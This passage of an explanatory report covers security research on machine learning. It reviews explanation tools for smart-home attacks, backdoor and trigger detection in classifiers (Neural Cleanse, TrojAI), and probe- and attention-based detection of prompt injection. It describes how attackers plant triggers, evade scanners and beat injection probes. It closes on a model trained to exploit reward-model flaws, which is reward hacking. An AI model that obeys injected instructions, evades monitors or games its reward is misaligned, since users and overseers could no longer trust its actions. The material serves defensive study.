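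### Diagnosing

The tool worked well for the attack that residents had practised. Loukas reports that it led them to the right advice in 19 of 22 uses after simple poisoning, 9 of 21 after stealthy poisoning and 2 of 8 after price manipulation. Vasalou and colleagues report a similarly sharp drop, with accuracies of 90%, 45% and 10%. The two sets of figures differ most for price manipulation, probably because the 10% was calculated from all 20 price attacks instead of the eight uses of the tool.

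Most wrong answers led to a diagnosis of simple poisoning. Residents expected to find the attack they had seen in training, so they rushed through the questions and gave answers that fit it. The tool then gave them that diagnosis, which strengthened their belief that all the attacks were the same. The videos might have corrected this, but nearly everyone watched one only after their first attack. Carrie, who kept watching them, called them "almost the most useful part".

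The questions may have confused residents, and Vasalou and colleagues suggest explaining the cause of an attack as residents answer. But training covered only one attack, so residents may have just needed practice with the other two, stealthy poisoning and price manipulation. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. Half an hour of training on those two attacks might have changed the results a great deal.

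The tool was more useful for false alarms. Loukas reports a correct outcome in six of eight cases with no attack, while Vasalou and colleagues say that everyone who raised a false alarm used the tool to rule out an attack. The causes these users found included faulty valves that buzzed too often and a room that was cold because the central thermostat was elsewhere.

### Responding

Loukas counts 39 correct actions out of 50 responses to attacks, or 78%, even though the diagnosis was often wrong. The share is probably this high because a reset was the right response to both kinds of poisoning. Residents had noticed exactly 39 poisoning attacks, so resetting the profile every time would produce the same number of correct actions without any diagnosis. Vasalou and colleagues found that in a third of the attacks, residents reset the profile before they opened the tool. None of the four households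 that recorded a price manipulation responded to it correctly.

Resetting Squid erased what the household had taught it, and eight of the ten households did not consistently retrain it afterwards. These households then had to judge whether a temperature was suspicious using a default model they did not know well, which caused some of the false alarms. Ernesto gave up on teaching Squid because another attack would probably force him to start again. Resetting during a poisoning attack was also useless, since the remaining false entries would corrupt the new profile.

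Vasalou and colleagues recommend a "universal action" that is safe when the cause is unknown. In Squid, this could have been switching to manual mode, which takes control away from the AI and gives the resident time to investigate. This seems to me the most practical lesson for manufacturers, because residents would not need to diagnose the problem before acting.

### What the experiment leaves open

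Every household had the explanations, so the study had no comparison group. Residents also had good reasons to be alert, because the researchers told them to expect attacks and offered £10 for each one they diagnosed. The attacks were also timed for when people were usually at home. Fifteen participants regularly searched the app for attacks, often daily, but within the month five of them had gradually switched to waiting for the room to get cold or the valve to buzz. In ordinary life, few people would check their heating for attacks even that often.

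The nearest thing to a comparison is SmartThermo, an earlier heating study with a similar learning method but fewer explanations. Several of its users wrongly thought that the system learned their preferences by time of day, and McAreavey and colleagues found no such mistake among Squid's users. However, Squid differed in other ways, such as having separate profiles, and people who understand a thermostat may still miss an attack on it. McAreavey and colleagues also summarise a survey of 97 user studies, in which Rong and colleagues found that explanations make people more likely to believe they understand a system, but that belief can be wrong.

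The sample was small and unusually likely to do well. The team had wanted 20 households in social housing but got ten middle-class ones, nine of them from personal networks, and all but one of the participants had a higher education. Even so, the page of four charts was the least used feature throughout, and many participants misunderstood the display of uncertainty. The small tablet screen made the charts harder to read, which may explain some of this. But if these residents struggled with a model of two numbers, a more complicated one would probably be harder.

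A better test would randomly give half the homes the log and gauge and the other half only a temperature control, without paying anyone for detections. Loukas named a laboratory experiment and a comparison of different kinds of explanation as next steps.

### The security advice people already get

CHAI also reviewed 105 security recommendations for connected devices from bodies such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Loukas reports that 75 of them applied to common AI devices and did not require much time or expertise. Only five had substantial scientific evidence behind them. Four concern passwords, and the fifth is to turn off a service when it is not needed. The other recommendations may still be sound, since a lack of evidence does not show that they fail. But the five well-supported ones are all preventive, so they do not help a resident whose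 heating is already behaving strangely.

*Cybersecurity Guidance for Smart Homes*, a separate review of government guidance in eleven countries, looked for help after a breach. It found plenty of general advice and accessible ways to report an incident. Help Net Security's *Don't count on government guidance after a smart home breach* lists the most repeated instructions, including updating regularly (18 times) and changing default login details for smart devices (15 times).

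Direct warnings alone are not enough. Vasalou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rodriguez and colleagues in which people tended to ignore notifications of an attack at first. Just over half received more than one, and 11% needed at least ten. In another study they cite, most customers failed to complete the steps their internet provider sent them for dealing with an infected device. Finding out whether people would act sooner if given an explanation would require comparing the same warning with and without one.

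### What users understand about threats

People also need to believe that an attack is possible before they look for one. In *User experiences with simulated cyber-physical attacks on smart home IoT*, researchers gave smart devices to nine Dutch and seven British households and simulated attacks, such as a light switching on or off. Participants' awareness of security and privacy risks and their concern about them were both rather low. CHAI's participants had been told about the attacks but still found them implausible, because they could not see what anyone would gain from making a radiator go cold. An attack on the whole energy grid made more sense to them, but they thought the energy company or software provider should deal with it.

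A resident can notice that a room is cold, while a provider can see that the same thing has happened in thousands of homes at once. If an attacker manipulated prices, the provider could compare the prices it sent with those the devices received, which no household could do.

Voice assistants and chatbots raise a different difficulty, because an attack on their users may have no obvious symptom. According to King's College London's *AI Privacy and Security*, members of the SAIS team studied in 2019 how people perceive the security and privacy of home assistants, and in 2021 what privacy norms they expect. The group's more recent work extends to chatbots. HASP Lab's *AI Privacy and Security* lists a 2025 paper by Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues whose title states its main finding, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*.

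That threat is close to the kind CHAI excluded. A chatbot built to collect personal details can answer every question well, so the user sees no warning sign like a cold room or a strange log entry. Asking the chatbot why it asks for an address would not help much, since its builder also controls the answer. A useful warning would have to come from elsewhere, such as the phone's operating system or the app store.

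## What do explanations reveal about weak points in classifiers?

Engineers can do much more with explanations than CHAI's residents could, because they can query a classifier thousands of times, examine its internals and sometimes inspect its training data. But explanations are much better for confirming a suspected flaw than for finding one that nobody has thought of. Automated searches can work well when engineers know what kind of flaw to look for but not where it is.

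### Finding shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The best-known example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. For each photograph they computed a heat map, a feature attribution drawn over the image. On some horse pictures, the map highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner instead of the horse.

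Nobody can look through thousands of heat maps, so the researchers also used a program to group similar ones. A person then only has to look at a few maps from each group, and an unusual group suggests that the classifier is using an unusual strategy. To test for such a strategy, the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture and pasted it onto a picture of a car, and the classifier's answers changed accordingly.

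That experiment is also an attack, because anyone who knows about the tag can use it to make the classifier label an image as a horse. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure a model's dependence on a shortcut feature in the same way. They add the feature to inputs that lack it and that the model does not assign to the linked class, then count how many the model now assigns to that class. They call the result a spurious score, which a security researcher would call the success rate of an evasion attack.

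Shortcuts can do harm without an attacker, as with a hip-fracture model, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. But attackers can also exploit them. If most fraud cases in the benefit office's archive came in on paper forms, because investigators used to check those first, a classifier trained on the archive could learn to rate online claims as less likely to be fraudulent. A dishonest claimant would then only need to apply online, whereas planting a backdoor would require access to the archive.

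The same overlap appeared in TrojAI, IARPA's programme on backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "natural trojans" for weaknesses that a model picks up by itself, such as always associating cows with grass.

### Searching for a hidden trigger

A backdoor is harder to see than a shortcut because its trigger is absent from ordinary test data. A heat map of an ordinary stop sign would not show what happens when someone adds a sticker. Neural Cleanse, a method that Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, therefore searches for the trigger. It looks for the smallest single edit that moves every input into the same class, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes only one decision.

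For a target class t, the program adjusts a pattern p and a mask m to minimise

average error of f((1 − m)·x + m·p) against class t + λ × size of m

f is the classifier and x is a clean image. The mask is 0 where the original pixel stays and 1 where the pattern replaces it, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large masks. The program repeats the search for every class. Making a clean model classify every road sign as "speed limit 80" takes a large patch. In a backdoored model, a small patch is enough for one class because the attacker has already trained in a shortcut to it.

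The program then checks whether the smallest patch is suspiciously small. Suppose a classifier has seven classes and the search finds patches of 95, 102, 88, 110, 99, 12 and 105 pixels. The median is 99. The distances from the median are 4, 3, 11, 11, 0, 87 and 6, and their own median is 6. Multiplying that by 1.4826, a constant that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives a unit of 8.9 pixels. The 12-pixel patch is 87 / 8.9 = 9.8 units below the median, while no other patch is more than 1.3 units away. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose patch is more than 2 units below the median, so it flags the sixth class. It also gives the engineer an approximate copy of the trigger, which she can test.

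Searching every class is slow, and much of the later work in TrojAI went into speeding it up. K-Arm, from a team led by Purdue University, works on one promising class at a time and cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early scanner. The reduction was larger still for object detectors, which label several things in one picture. According to Reese and colleagues, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to check a model, while the programme allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's replacement scanner took a few hundred seconds.

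All of these searches assume that the trigger is small and always the same. An attacker can break that assumption by using, for example, any picture containing a red car as the trigger. Researchers at Indiana University also built an attack, GRASP, that gets past searches of this type without weakening the backdoor.

### Spotting unusual attribution patterns

If a small sticker determines the output, a feature attribution should concentrate on the sticker. A defender can use this to reject a single suspicious input or to test a whole model. Boston University's team in TrojAI tested whole models. They took models known to be clean or backdoored, multiplied each input feature by the gradient of the model's error, and trained a second classifier on the resulting maps to tell the two groups apart.

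In the round on detectors of malicious PDF files, this approach identified backdoored models with an AUC of up to 0.99. AUC is the probability that the approach gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team warns that results depend heavily on the baseline input that some attribution methods use for comparison. They also expect the approach to be unsuitable for object detection, where triggers usually leave no clear mark in the attribution.

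Explanations can sometimes reveal a backdoor even when its trigger is absent. A team at SRI International studied software agents that had learned to cross a small simulated world containing lava. In a normal agent, attribution showed that lava counted against moving towards it. In a backdoored agent, this negative attribution was missing, even in ordinary scenes. A detector trained on this difference reached an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 in new environments without adjustment.

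The defender's choice of attribution method can determine whether attributions reveal an evasion attempt. Bhusal and colleagues compared normal images with images altered for evasion. The plain gradient showed a difference in how the attributions were spread, but integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, showed no statistically significant difference. An attacker who expects this check may also manipulate the attributions.

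### Tracing poisoned training records

The methods above examine a finished model. Influence functions point back to the training data. Koh and Liang, who brought them to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate how much a training record z affects the error on a test case by

influence = −(gradient of test error) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of error on z)

The last term is the direction in which the training record pulls the model's parameters. H describes how sharply the training error curves, which determines how far the parameters move, and the first term converts that movement into a change on the test case. An engineer starts with a suspicious output, ranks the training records by their influence on it, and reads the most influential ones.

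A simplified benefit office shows how this works. Suppose the office estimates only one weight, w, by fitting "severity = w × discrepancy" to old cases. Three honest cases have discrepancies of 2, 4 and 6 (in hundreds of euros) and severities of 1, 2 and 3, so w is 0.5. An attacker adds a case with a discrepancy of 8 and a severity of 0, and w falls to 0.23. The influence calculation estimates that removing the planted case would raise w by 0.12, while removing any honest case would lower it by at most 0.08. The planted case comes first in the ranking. (Removing it would actually raise w by 0.27. The estimate is too low because it assumes that one record makes little difference, which is not true with four.)

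Now suppose the attacker plants three copies of that case. The weight falls to 0.11, but each copy has an estimated effect of only 0.03 because removing one would leave the other two. The honest case with a discrepancy of 6 now has the largest effect, at 0.06, so an engineer looking for the most influential record would wrongly pick that one. If she already suspected that large discrepancies were scoring too low, she would look only at records that pull the weight down, and she would find just the three copies.

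*Influence functions in deep learning are fragile*, a 2020 paper by Basu, Pope and Feizi, suggests that influence estimates can be poor in large neural networks. Many organisations also cannot compute these estimates because they buy or download their models and never see the training data. For that reason, TrojAI mostly left the search for poisoned records out of its scope and concentrated on finished models.

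### Tests with a flaw nobody mentioned

In many of the examples so far, which make explanations look very capable, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when researchers do not know. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class in the training data as a shortcut. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for all three shortcuts.

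They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity, treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. When the test image contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps matched the tag's location fairly well, scoring 0.47 to 0.88 across four attribution methods and three datasets. None of the methods reliably showed the blurred background.

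The false alarms are more worrying. When the researchers gave tagged images to normal models, which did not use the tag, the heat maps often highlighted it anyway. For the plain gradient on dog photographs, the normal model's maps matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than those from the model that relied on it (0.71). An engineer who saw only the normal model's maps would have wrongly concluded that it relied on the tag.

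To imitate an engineer who does not know about the tag, the researchers compared the two models' maps on images without it. They concluded that the maps would not alert her, but the numbers are hard to interpret. For the plain gradient on hand X-rays, the similarity was only 0.37, so the maps differed. However, two separately trained models can produce different maps even if neither uses a shortcut, so the difference matters only if it exceeds the usual variation between normal models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations from models with and without shortcuts, and its subtitle claims that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts.

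Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, most of them with explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants had been told about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is a feature attribution method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.

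| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median from 4 to 3 even among participants who had not been told about shortcuts. But a 3 means "not sure", and the people who saw influence functions gave the sound model a 3 as well. TCAV's advantage also depends on prior knowledge, because someone has to supply examples of the tag before the method can test for it.

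In a harder test, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors of three kinds in an image classifier. Even with images that already contained the trigger, the 16 attribution tools they tried often failed to pick it out. They also tested tools that generate images to show what the classifier associates with a class, which do not need an example of the trigger. No single tool of this kind exposed all 12 backdoors.

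### What TrojAI found

TrojAI was much larger than either of those studies. It started in 2020 and ran 24 rounds on detecting backdoors in models. The models' tasks included reading road signs, judging the tone of reviews, spotting malicious files and, near the end, generating text. In each round, NIST and its partners trained clean and backdoored models and gave some of them, with labels, to the competing teams. The teams then submitted detectors as sealed software. NIST ran these on hidden models, with no internet connection and no way for researchers to intervene.

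Most teams used one of two approaches. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model, so it does not explain the model's behaviour. It is fast and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, but it performs much worse on large models. The second, trigger inversion, extends the search that Neural Cleanse introduced, and Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful".

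They list AUCs for trigger inversion and related methods in 17 rounds. The best team reached at least 0.91 in 15 of them. This selection of rounds shows how much the results varied:

| Task of the model | Date | Best AUC | Lowest AUC listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Judging sentiment | April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.86 | only one listed |
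| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.93 | only one listed |
| Checking Android app files | November 2023 | 0.99 | only one listed |
| Spotting attackers' network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 | only one listed |

These results are good, but the 17 rounds may overstate how well the methods work. Reese and colleagues introduce the list by noting that trigger inversion reached acceptable performance in more than half of the programme's rounds, so the list may leave out the rounds where it did not. The teams also wrote the chapters on their own methods.

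When the evaluators tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two, many that had done well in their own round did poorly, though the Purdue team's detectors carried over better with each round. A separate analysis found that the detectors coped well with different network designs but were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. In later rounds the organisers released only a few labelled models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored, but most teams adapted their methods.

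False alarms persisted across the rounds. In most rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In several rounds, these models tended to have been trained more strongly against evasion than other clean models, so a defence against one attack may have made them look like victims of another. In one round, half of the wrongly flagged models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets.

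The evaluators suspected that some of these road-sign classifiers had real weaknesses, so they tried to build small patches that would fool them. They tested both clean and backdoored models, and sometimes rediscovered a planted trigger in the backdoored ones. Excluding those rediscovered triggers, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool. A search for small triggers could therefore find one in a clean model. No attacker would have planted it, but a sticker could still fool the classifier.

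False alarms would also matter more outside the competition, in which about half of the models were backdoored. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of all models are backdoored, nine out of ten flags are correct. If one in a thousand is backdoored, only about one flag in 112 is correct. A company checking downloaded models would therefore need to confirm each flag. Trigger inversion has an advantage over weight analysis here because it produces a trigger that the company can test.

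The programme's repair methods often reduced the effect of backdoor triggers, but Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem and that a defender cannot be sure a repaired model is clean. They also leave explanations that a human operator can understand to future work. Most of the programme's detectors returned a probability, which gives a customer a reason to distrust a model but does not show her what is wrong with it.

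### Explanations for security analysts

Security analysts use explanations in their daily work, mostly to judge a single alert. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers for *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* and classified 75 of them. In 58% of those 75, the explanations were meant to help users of finished models. For example, a malware analyst might want to know why a detector flagged a file as malicious, or a software developer which lines of code a model marked as vulnerable.

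Bhusal and colleagues give the example of a port scan, in which an attacker tries many entry points of a computer to see which respond. An analyst can trust the alert more if the explanation points to many short connections with few successful logins, because that is what a port scan looks like. If the explanation points to something irrelevant, the detector may be using a shortcut. To make this check, the analyst must already have a description of the attack, which she would not have for an entirely new one.

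Nadeem and colleagues found that researchers had tested explanations on users in only 14% of cases, although most of the tools were intended for users. Only 22.3% of the literature supported the people who design the models, who could remove a shortcut before an attacker finds it. The review includes a tutorial for designers on debugging a network attack detector. In some examples the explanations help to find and remove misleading features, but in others they could lead the designer to the wrong conclusion. Nadeem and colleagues recommend considering a model simple enough to read directly, though some studies they reviewed had lost that advantage by replacing feature names with numbers.

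The second review found problems with how researchers evaluate explanations. Many rely on numerical scores alone, and a method can score well while giving high importance to irrelevant features. Bhusal and colleagues found that methods that work backwards through the network identified relevant features better than LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP are common choices because they work on almost any model, but they may be less accurate in this setting. The security experts who judged the explanations found them hard to use and often inconsistent with what they knew.

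### Confirming a flaw and discovering one

Two TrojAI experiments on language models show how much prior knowledge matters. In one, researchers studied a question-answering model with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". Without using any information about the backdoor, they trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activity as a long list of features that are mostly inactive and, ideally, easy to interpret. Some of the features had clear themes, such as quantities or music. But when the researchers compared texts with and without the trigger, they could not identify any feature that belonged to the backdoor, even though they knew the trigger word.

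In the other experiment, the researchers used labelled examples. They recorded the internal activity of 40 language models, each with one or more backdoors, when a backdoor was active and when it was not, and used the difference between the two averages as a detector. The median AUC was 0.993, which is slightly too high because they chose the best layer of each model after seeing the test results. Although the two experiments used different models, this very simple method succeeded with labels, while a much more elaborate method had failed without them.

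Trigger inversion falls between these cases because the engineer has to know roughly what form the trigger takes, but not the trigger itself. Its results in TrojAI are the best evidence that this much knowledge can be enough.

An engineer at the benefit office who suspects the employer code can settle the matter quickly by changing the code on a few hundred old claims and comparing the scores. If she doesn't suspect a particular entry, she can run a program that looks for any single entry that clears every claim. This would also find the employer-code backdoor, but it would miss a trigger made up of three ordinary entries that only work together, unless she thought to search for combinations. Feature attributions for honest claims would probably not show her either trigger.

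## What does interpretability reveal about attacks on language models?

An engineer can test the benefit office's scoring rule by changing one entry at a time, because the claim form has a fixed list of entries. A language model reads free text, so an attacker can word an injected instruction in countless ways and put it anywhere in a letter, an email or a web page. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of the attack inside the model, where different wordings might leave similar traces. Simple tools can often detect these traces, but it is much harder to keep false alarms low or to tell whether the model will obey the instruction.

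### How a probe reads activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of them, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations and estimates whether some property is present. Most of the probes in this research are linear, which means they calculate

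score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. A standard formula turns the score into a probability. To train the probe, engineers run the model on labelled examples, record h each time, and adjust w and b until the scores separate the two groups. The language model itself does not change.

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used probes to detect "task drift", which they define as any departure from the user's request caused by outside text. They count departures caused by harmless instructions too, because a model should not follow instructions from a document at all. The European research network ELSA partly funded the work.

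Their probe uses the change in the model's activations. The researchers first give the model only the user's request and record the activations of the last token. Then they add the document, record the activations again and subtract the first set from the second. The first set serves as a baseline for each request, so the probe requires no advance information about what users will ask for.

Suppose a caseworker at the benefit office asks an assistant to summarise a claimant's letter, and a hidden line in the letter tells the assistant to describe the claim as verified. With only two activations, and a probe with w = (0.5, 2) and b = −1, the calculation could look like this:

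| What the model has read | Activations | Change | Score | Probability of an injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | (1.0, 0.2) | – | – | – |
| Request and ordinary letter | (1.1, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.1) | −0.75 | 32% |
| Request and letter with the hidden line | (1.2, 1.4) | (0.2, 1.2) | 1.5 | 82% |

The office could then hold back the third case before the assistant writes a word.

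The researchers trained their probes on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested them on malicious requests and other material absent from the training data. The best layer in each of the six models gave an AUC of at least 0.99. In one check on a small model, they compared a direct instruction to name the capital of France with a passing remark that the reader might be wondering about it. Two early layers barely distinguished the instruction from the remark, with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.58, but the later layers reached about 0.99. The later layers therefore encode information beyond the topic of the text or the presence of a question.

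The probe did less well on a private collection of about 13,000 harder examples, which included very long documents and several languages. Its AUC was 0.93, while a commercial text classifier trained on similar data reached 0.96. After retraining on the same kind of data, the probe reached 0.99.

It is less clear what such a probe detects. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a second kind of probe, which measures how far the activations have moved, and found similar distances whether the model carried out the injected task or ignored it. Yet the distance shrank when they told the model more firmly to ignore instructions in the text. They say they do not know what the activations capture. The safest reading of a high score is that the model has processed part of the document as an instruction, whether or not it will obey.

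### Attention as a warning sign

*Attention Tracker* (2024), by Hung and colleagues, uses a different internal signal. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. During an injection, some heads shift from the user's instruction towards the injected text, which the researchers call the distraction effect. They measure it with a focus score:

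focus = attention to the user's instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the document)

The final score is the average focus of the heads that show the effect most clearly, and a low score suggests an attack. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the caseworker's request and 0.2 to the letter, its focus is 0.75. If the hidden line changes those shares to 0.3 and 0.5, the focus falls to 0.375.

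Attention Tracker works well on short prompts, for which *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) reports an average AUC of 0.97 across five models. The average fell to 0.57, close to guessing, on AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an assistant uses tools for tasks such as paying a bill, and the attacker's text sits in the data it reads. Tool outputs are long and structured, and the focus scores of clean and attacked cases mostly overlapped. In one model, about 42% of the attention heads gave more attention to the user's instruction during an attack, and Attention Tracker ignores such heads.

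Kawasaki and Lee's own version, which uses all the heads and weights each one, reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo examples but no more than 0.65 after training on any other data. They had only 51 AgentDojo examples, so these figures are rough. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, sponsored the research.

Attention looks more useful in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), a comparison by two researchers at Operant AI, another security company. They tested five internal signals on two models and reported results separately for successful and unsuccessful attacks. On a Qwen model, Attention Tracker had an AUC of 0.95 for successful attacks and 0.69 for unsuccessful ones. PIShield, a probe trained to detect the presence of injected text, had an AUC of 0.64 for successful attacks and 0.90 for unsuccessful ones. The second model, a version of Gemma, showed the same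 pattern, though PIShield reached 0.82 for successful attacks.

Their explanation is plausible, since a model has to draw on the injected text to follow it. It also means that a detector can have a good overall AUC and still be poor at detecting the attacks that do harm. But the prompts in this comparison clearly marked where the outside content began, which probably helped Attention Tracker, and an ordinary session with an assistant may not do this.

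### Unseen attacks and false alarms

The largest test so far covered eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight combinations of application, attack and system instructions from AgentDojo, then tested the probes on 16 combinations in which all three elements were new. The AUC ranged from 0.93 to 0.98, but these figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the layer for each model by its result on the same test.

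They also fed recorded sessions from other models into Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Qwen3-8B's probe did about as well on these sessions as the other models' own probes. This could matter for the many companies whose assistants run on a closed model, since they cannot see its activations but could run a small open model alongside it.

However, a probe can score high on AgentDojo without detecting injections at all. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, point out that the injected text arrives at predictable moments and usually makes the tool output longer. A classifier they trained on seven numbers describing position and length, with no information from the model, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. Position and length are a shortcut, like the photographer's tag on the horse pictures. Testing on new attacks does not expose the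 shortcut, because those attacks arrive at the same moments.

Kale and Vishwanath tested how much the probes relied on such shortcuts. They trained probes using the method of Dong and colleagues and tested them on harmless cases that closely matched real attacks. They then trained a second set of probes on data that included matched harmless examples. The table shows the median share of cases flagged across six models, in applications that the training data covered.

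| Case | Should the probe flag it? | Standard probe | Probe trained with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment in the same task, no injection | No | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | No | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | No | 90% | 33% |
| Attacker's request as plain text | Yes | 98% | 96% |

The standard probes detected a real signal, ranking attacks above the matching clean cases with a median AUC of 0.87. But at the default threshold they would have been nearly useless as an alarm. Even the improved probes flagged a third of the harmless instructions addressed to people, such as "please reply by Friday", which are very common in letters to a benefit office.

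The improved probes raised few false alarms in applications that were new to them, but at the default threshold they caught only 58% of the plain-text attacks. With a threshold set using ordinary traffic, they caught a median of 82% of the attacks that had fooled the assistant, though this depended heavily on the model. A company would need to test a probe on its own product before relying on it.

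A probe usually serves as a cheap first filter, and anything it flags goes to a slower check, often by a second language model, so false alarms cost money. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic already runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products. If an assistant reads a million tool outputs and 1% contain attacks, a probe that flags 1% of the harmless outputs sends 9,900 of them to the slower check, and one that flags 10% sends 99,000.

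### Why a model can register an attack and still obey

Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had flagged it. According to Gupta and Tembey's summary, in 47% of these turns the model identified the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 31%, the reasoning contained no explicit discussion of the risk. Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap", because the activations contain a usable warning that does not reliably change what the model does.

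They tried to close the gap with a program that monitors the probe's score. When the score passes 0.5, the program inserts a short passage about injection at the start of the model's reasoning. In difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%, and the model completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks. On the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the rate fell from 34.6% to zero.

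The probe was not always necessary. Adding a plain safety reminder to every tool result cut the rate for Qwen3.5-27B to 0.1% and barely affected performance on ordinary tasks. With the same reminder, the rate for Qwen3-8B was still 18.2%, so the probe was much more useful for that model. Companies planning to use a probe should try the reminder first, since it needs no access to activations.

A probe's score also explains very little. Dong and colleagues wrote 128 candidate descriptions of what their probes were responding to, and measured how closely each model's agreement with each description tracked the score. "Prompt-injection risk is present" was not the best match for any of the eight models, and it ranked 87th for one. The best match for Qwen3-8B was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. An engineer could use that to predict the probe's mistakes, since a harmless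 document might also contain such a directive.

### Attackers who know about the probe

In 2024 Abdelnabi and colleagues tried two ways of disguising an injection from their own detector, and neither worked. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a better test, a public contest in which 839 participants tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. The organisers told participants how the defences worked and let them see after each attempt which obstacles they had passed.

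When teams also had to extract a confidential figure from another email, and the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, 44% of the teams that tried got past the activation probe. 60% got past a text classifier, 32% got past a second language model acting as a judge, and 17% beat all the defences at once. Across the first phase, teams that eventually succeeded needed an average of 159 attempts against the probe, 89 against the classifier and 506 against the judge. The probe was therefore better than the classifier but worse than the much more expensive judge.

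The organisers later tested several versions of the probe on the first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool. The probes detected between 76% and 95% of these attacks, depending on which model supplied the activations, and flagged none of the harmless synthetic emails. These detection rates are useful but well below what the AUC of 0.99 from the original tests might suggest.

Other tests vary in how difficult they are for the attacker. Dong and colleagues report AUCs of at least 0.95 under two adaptive attacks. In one, a language model rewrote the injected text until it fooled the assistant, but did not try to fool the probe. In the other, the injected text included an instruction to the model not to encode any awareness of the attack. *AlignSentinel* (2026) found that its detector missed only slightly more attacks when the attacker adapted to it.

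In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a stronger attacker with full access to the model worked directly against the probe's score and reduced detection much more. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless inputs, the share of attacks the probe detected fell from 100% to 48%. A separate text classifier's detection rate fell only from 63% to 60%, so beating the probe did not mean beating the classifier too. The researchers treat the probe as an extra signal and not as a standalone defence.

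More generally, people can use knowledge of a model's internals to weaken its safeguards as well as to strengthen them.

### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

In all of these tests, the researchers could train the probe on examples of what it should detect. An auditor often has no such examples, because the concern is that someone has poisoned the training data or that training has gone wrong in a way nobody has noticed.

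In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up a blind test of this situation at Anthropic. They trained a model on documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model learned a broader objective, to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and it also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit. One symptom was that it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

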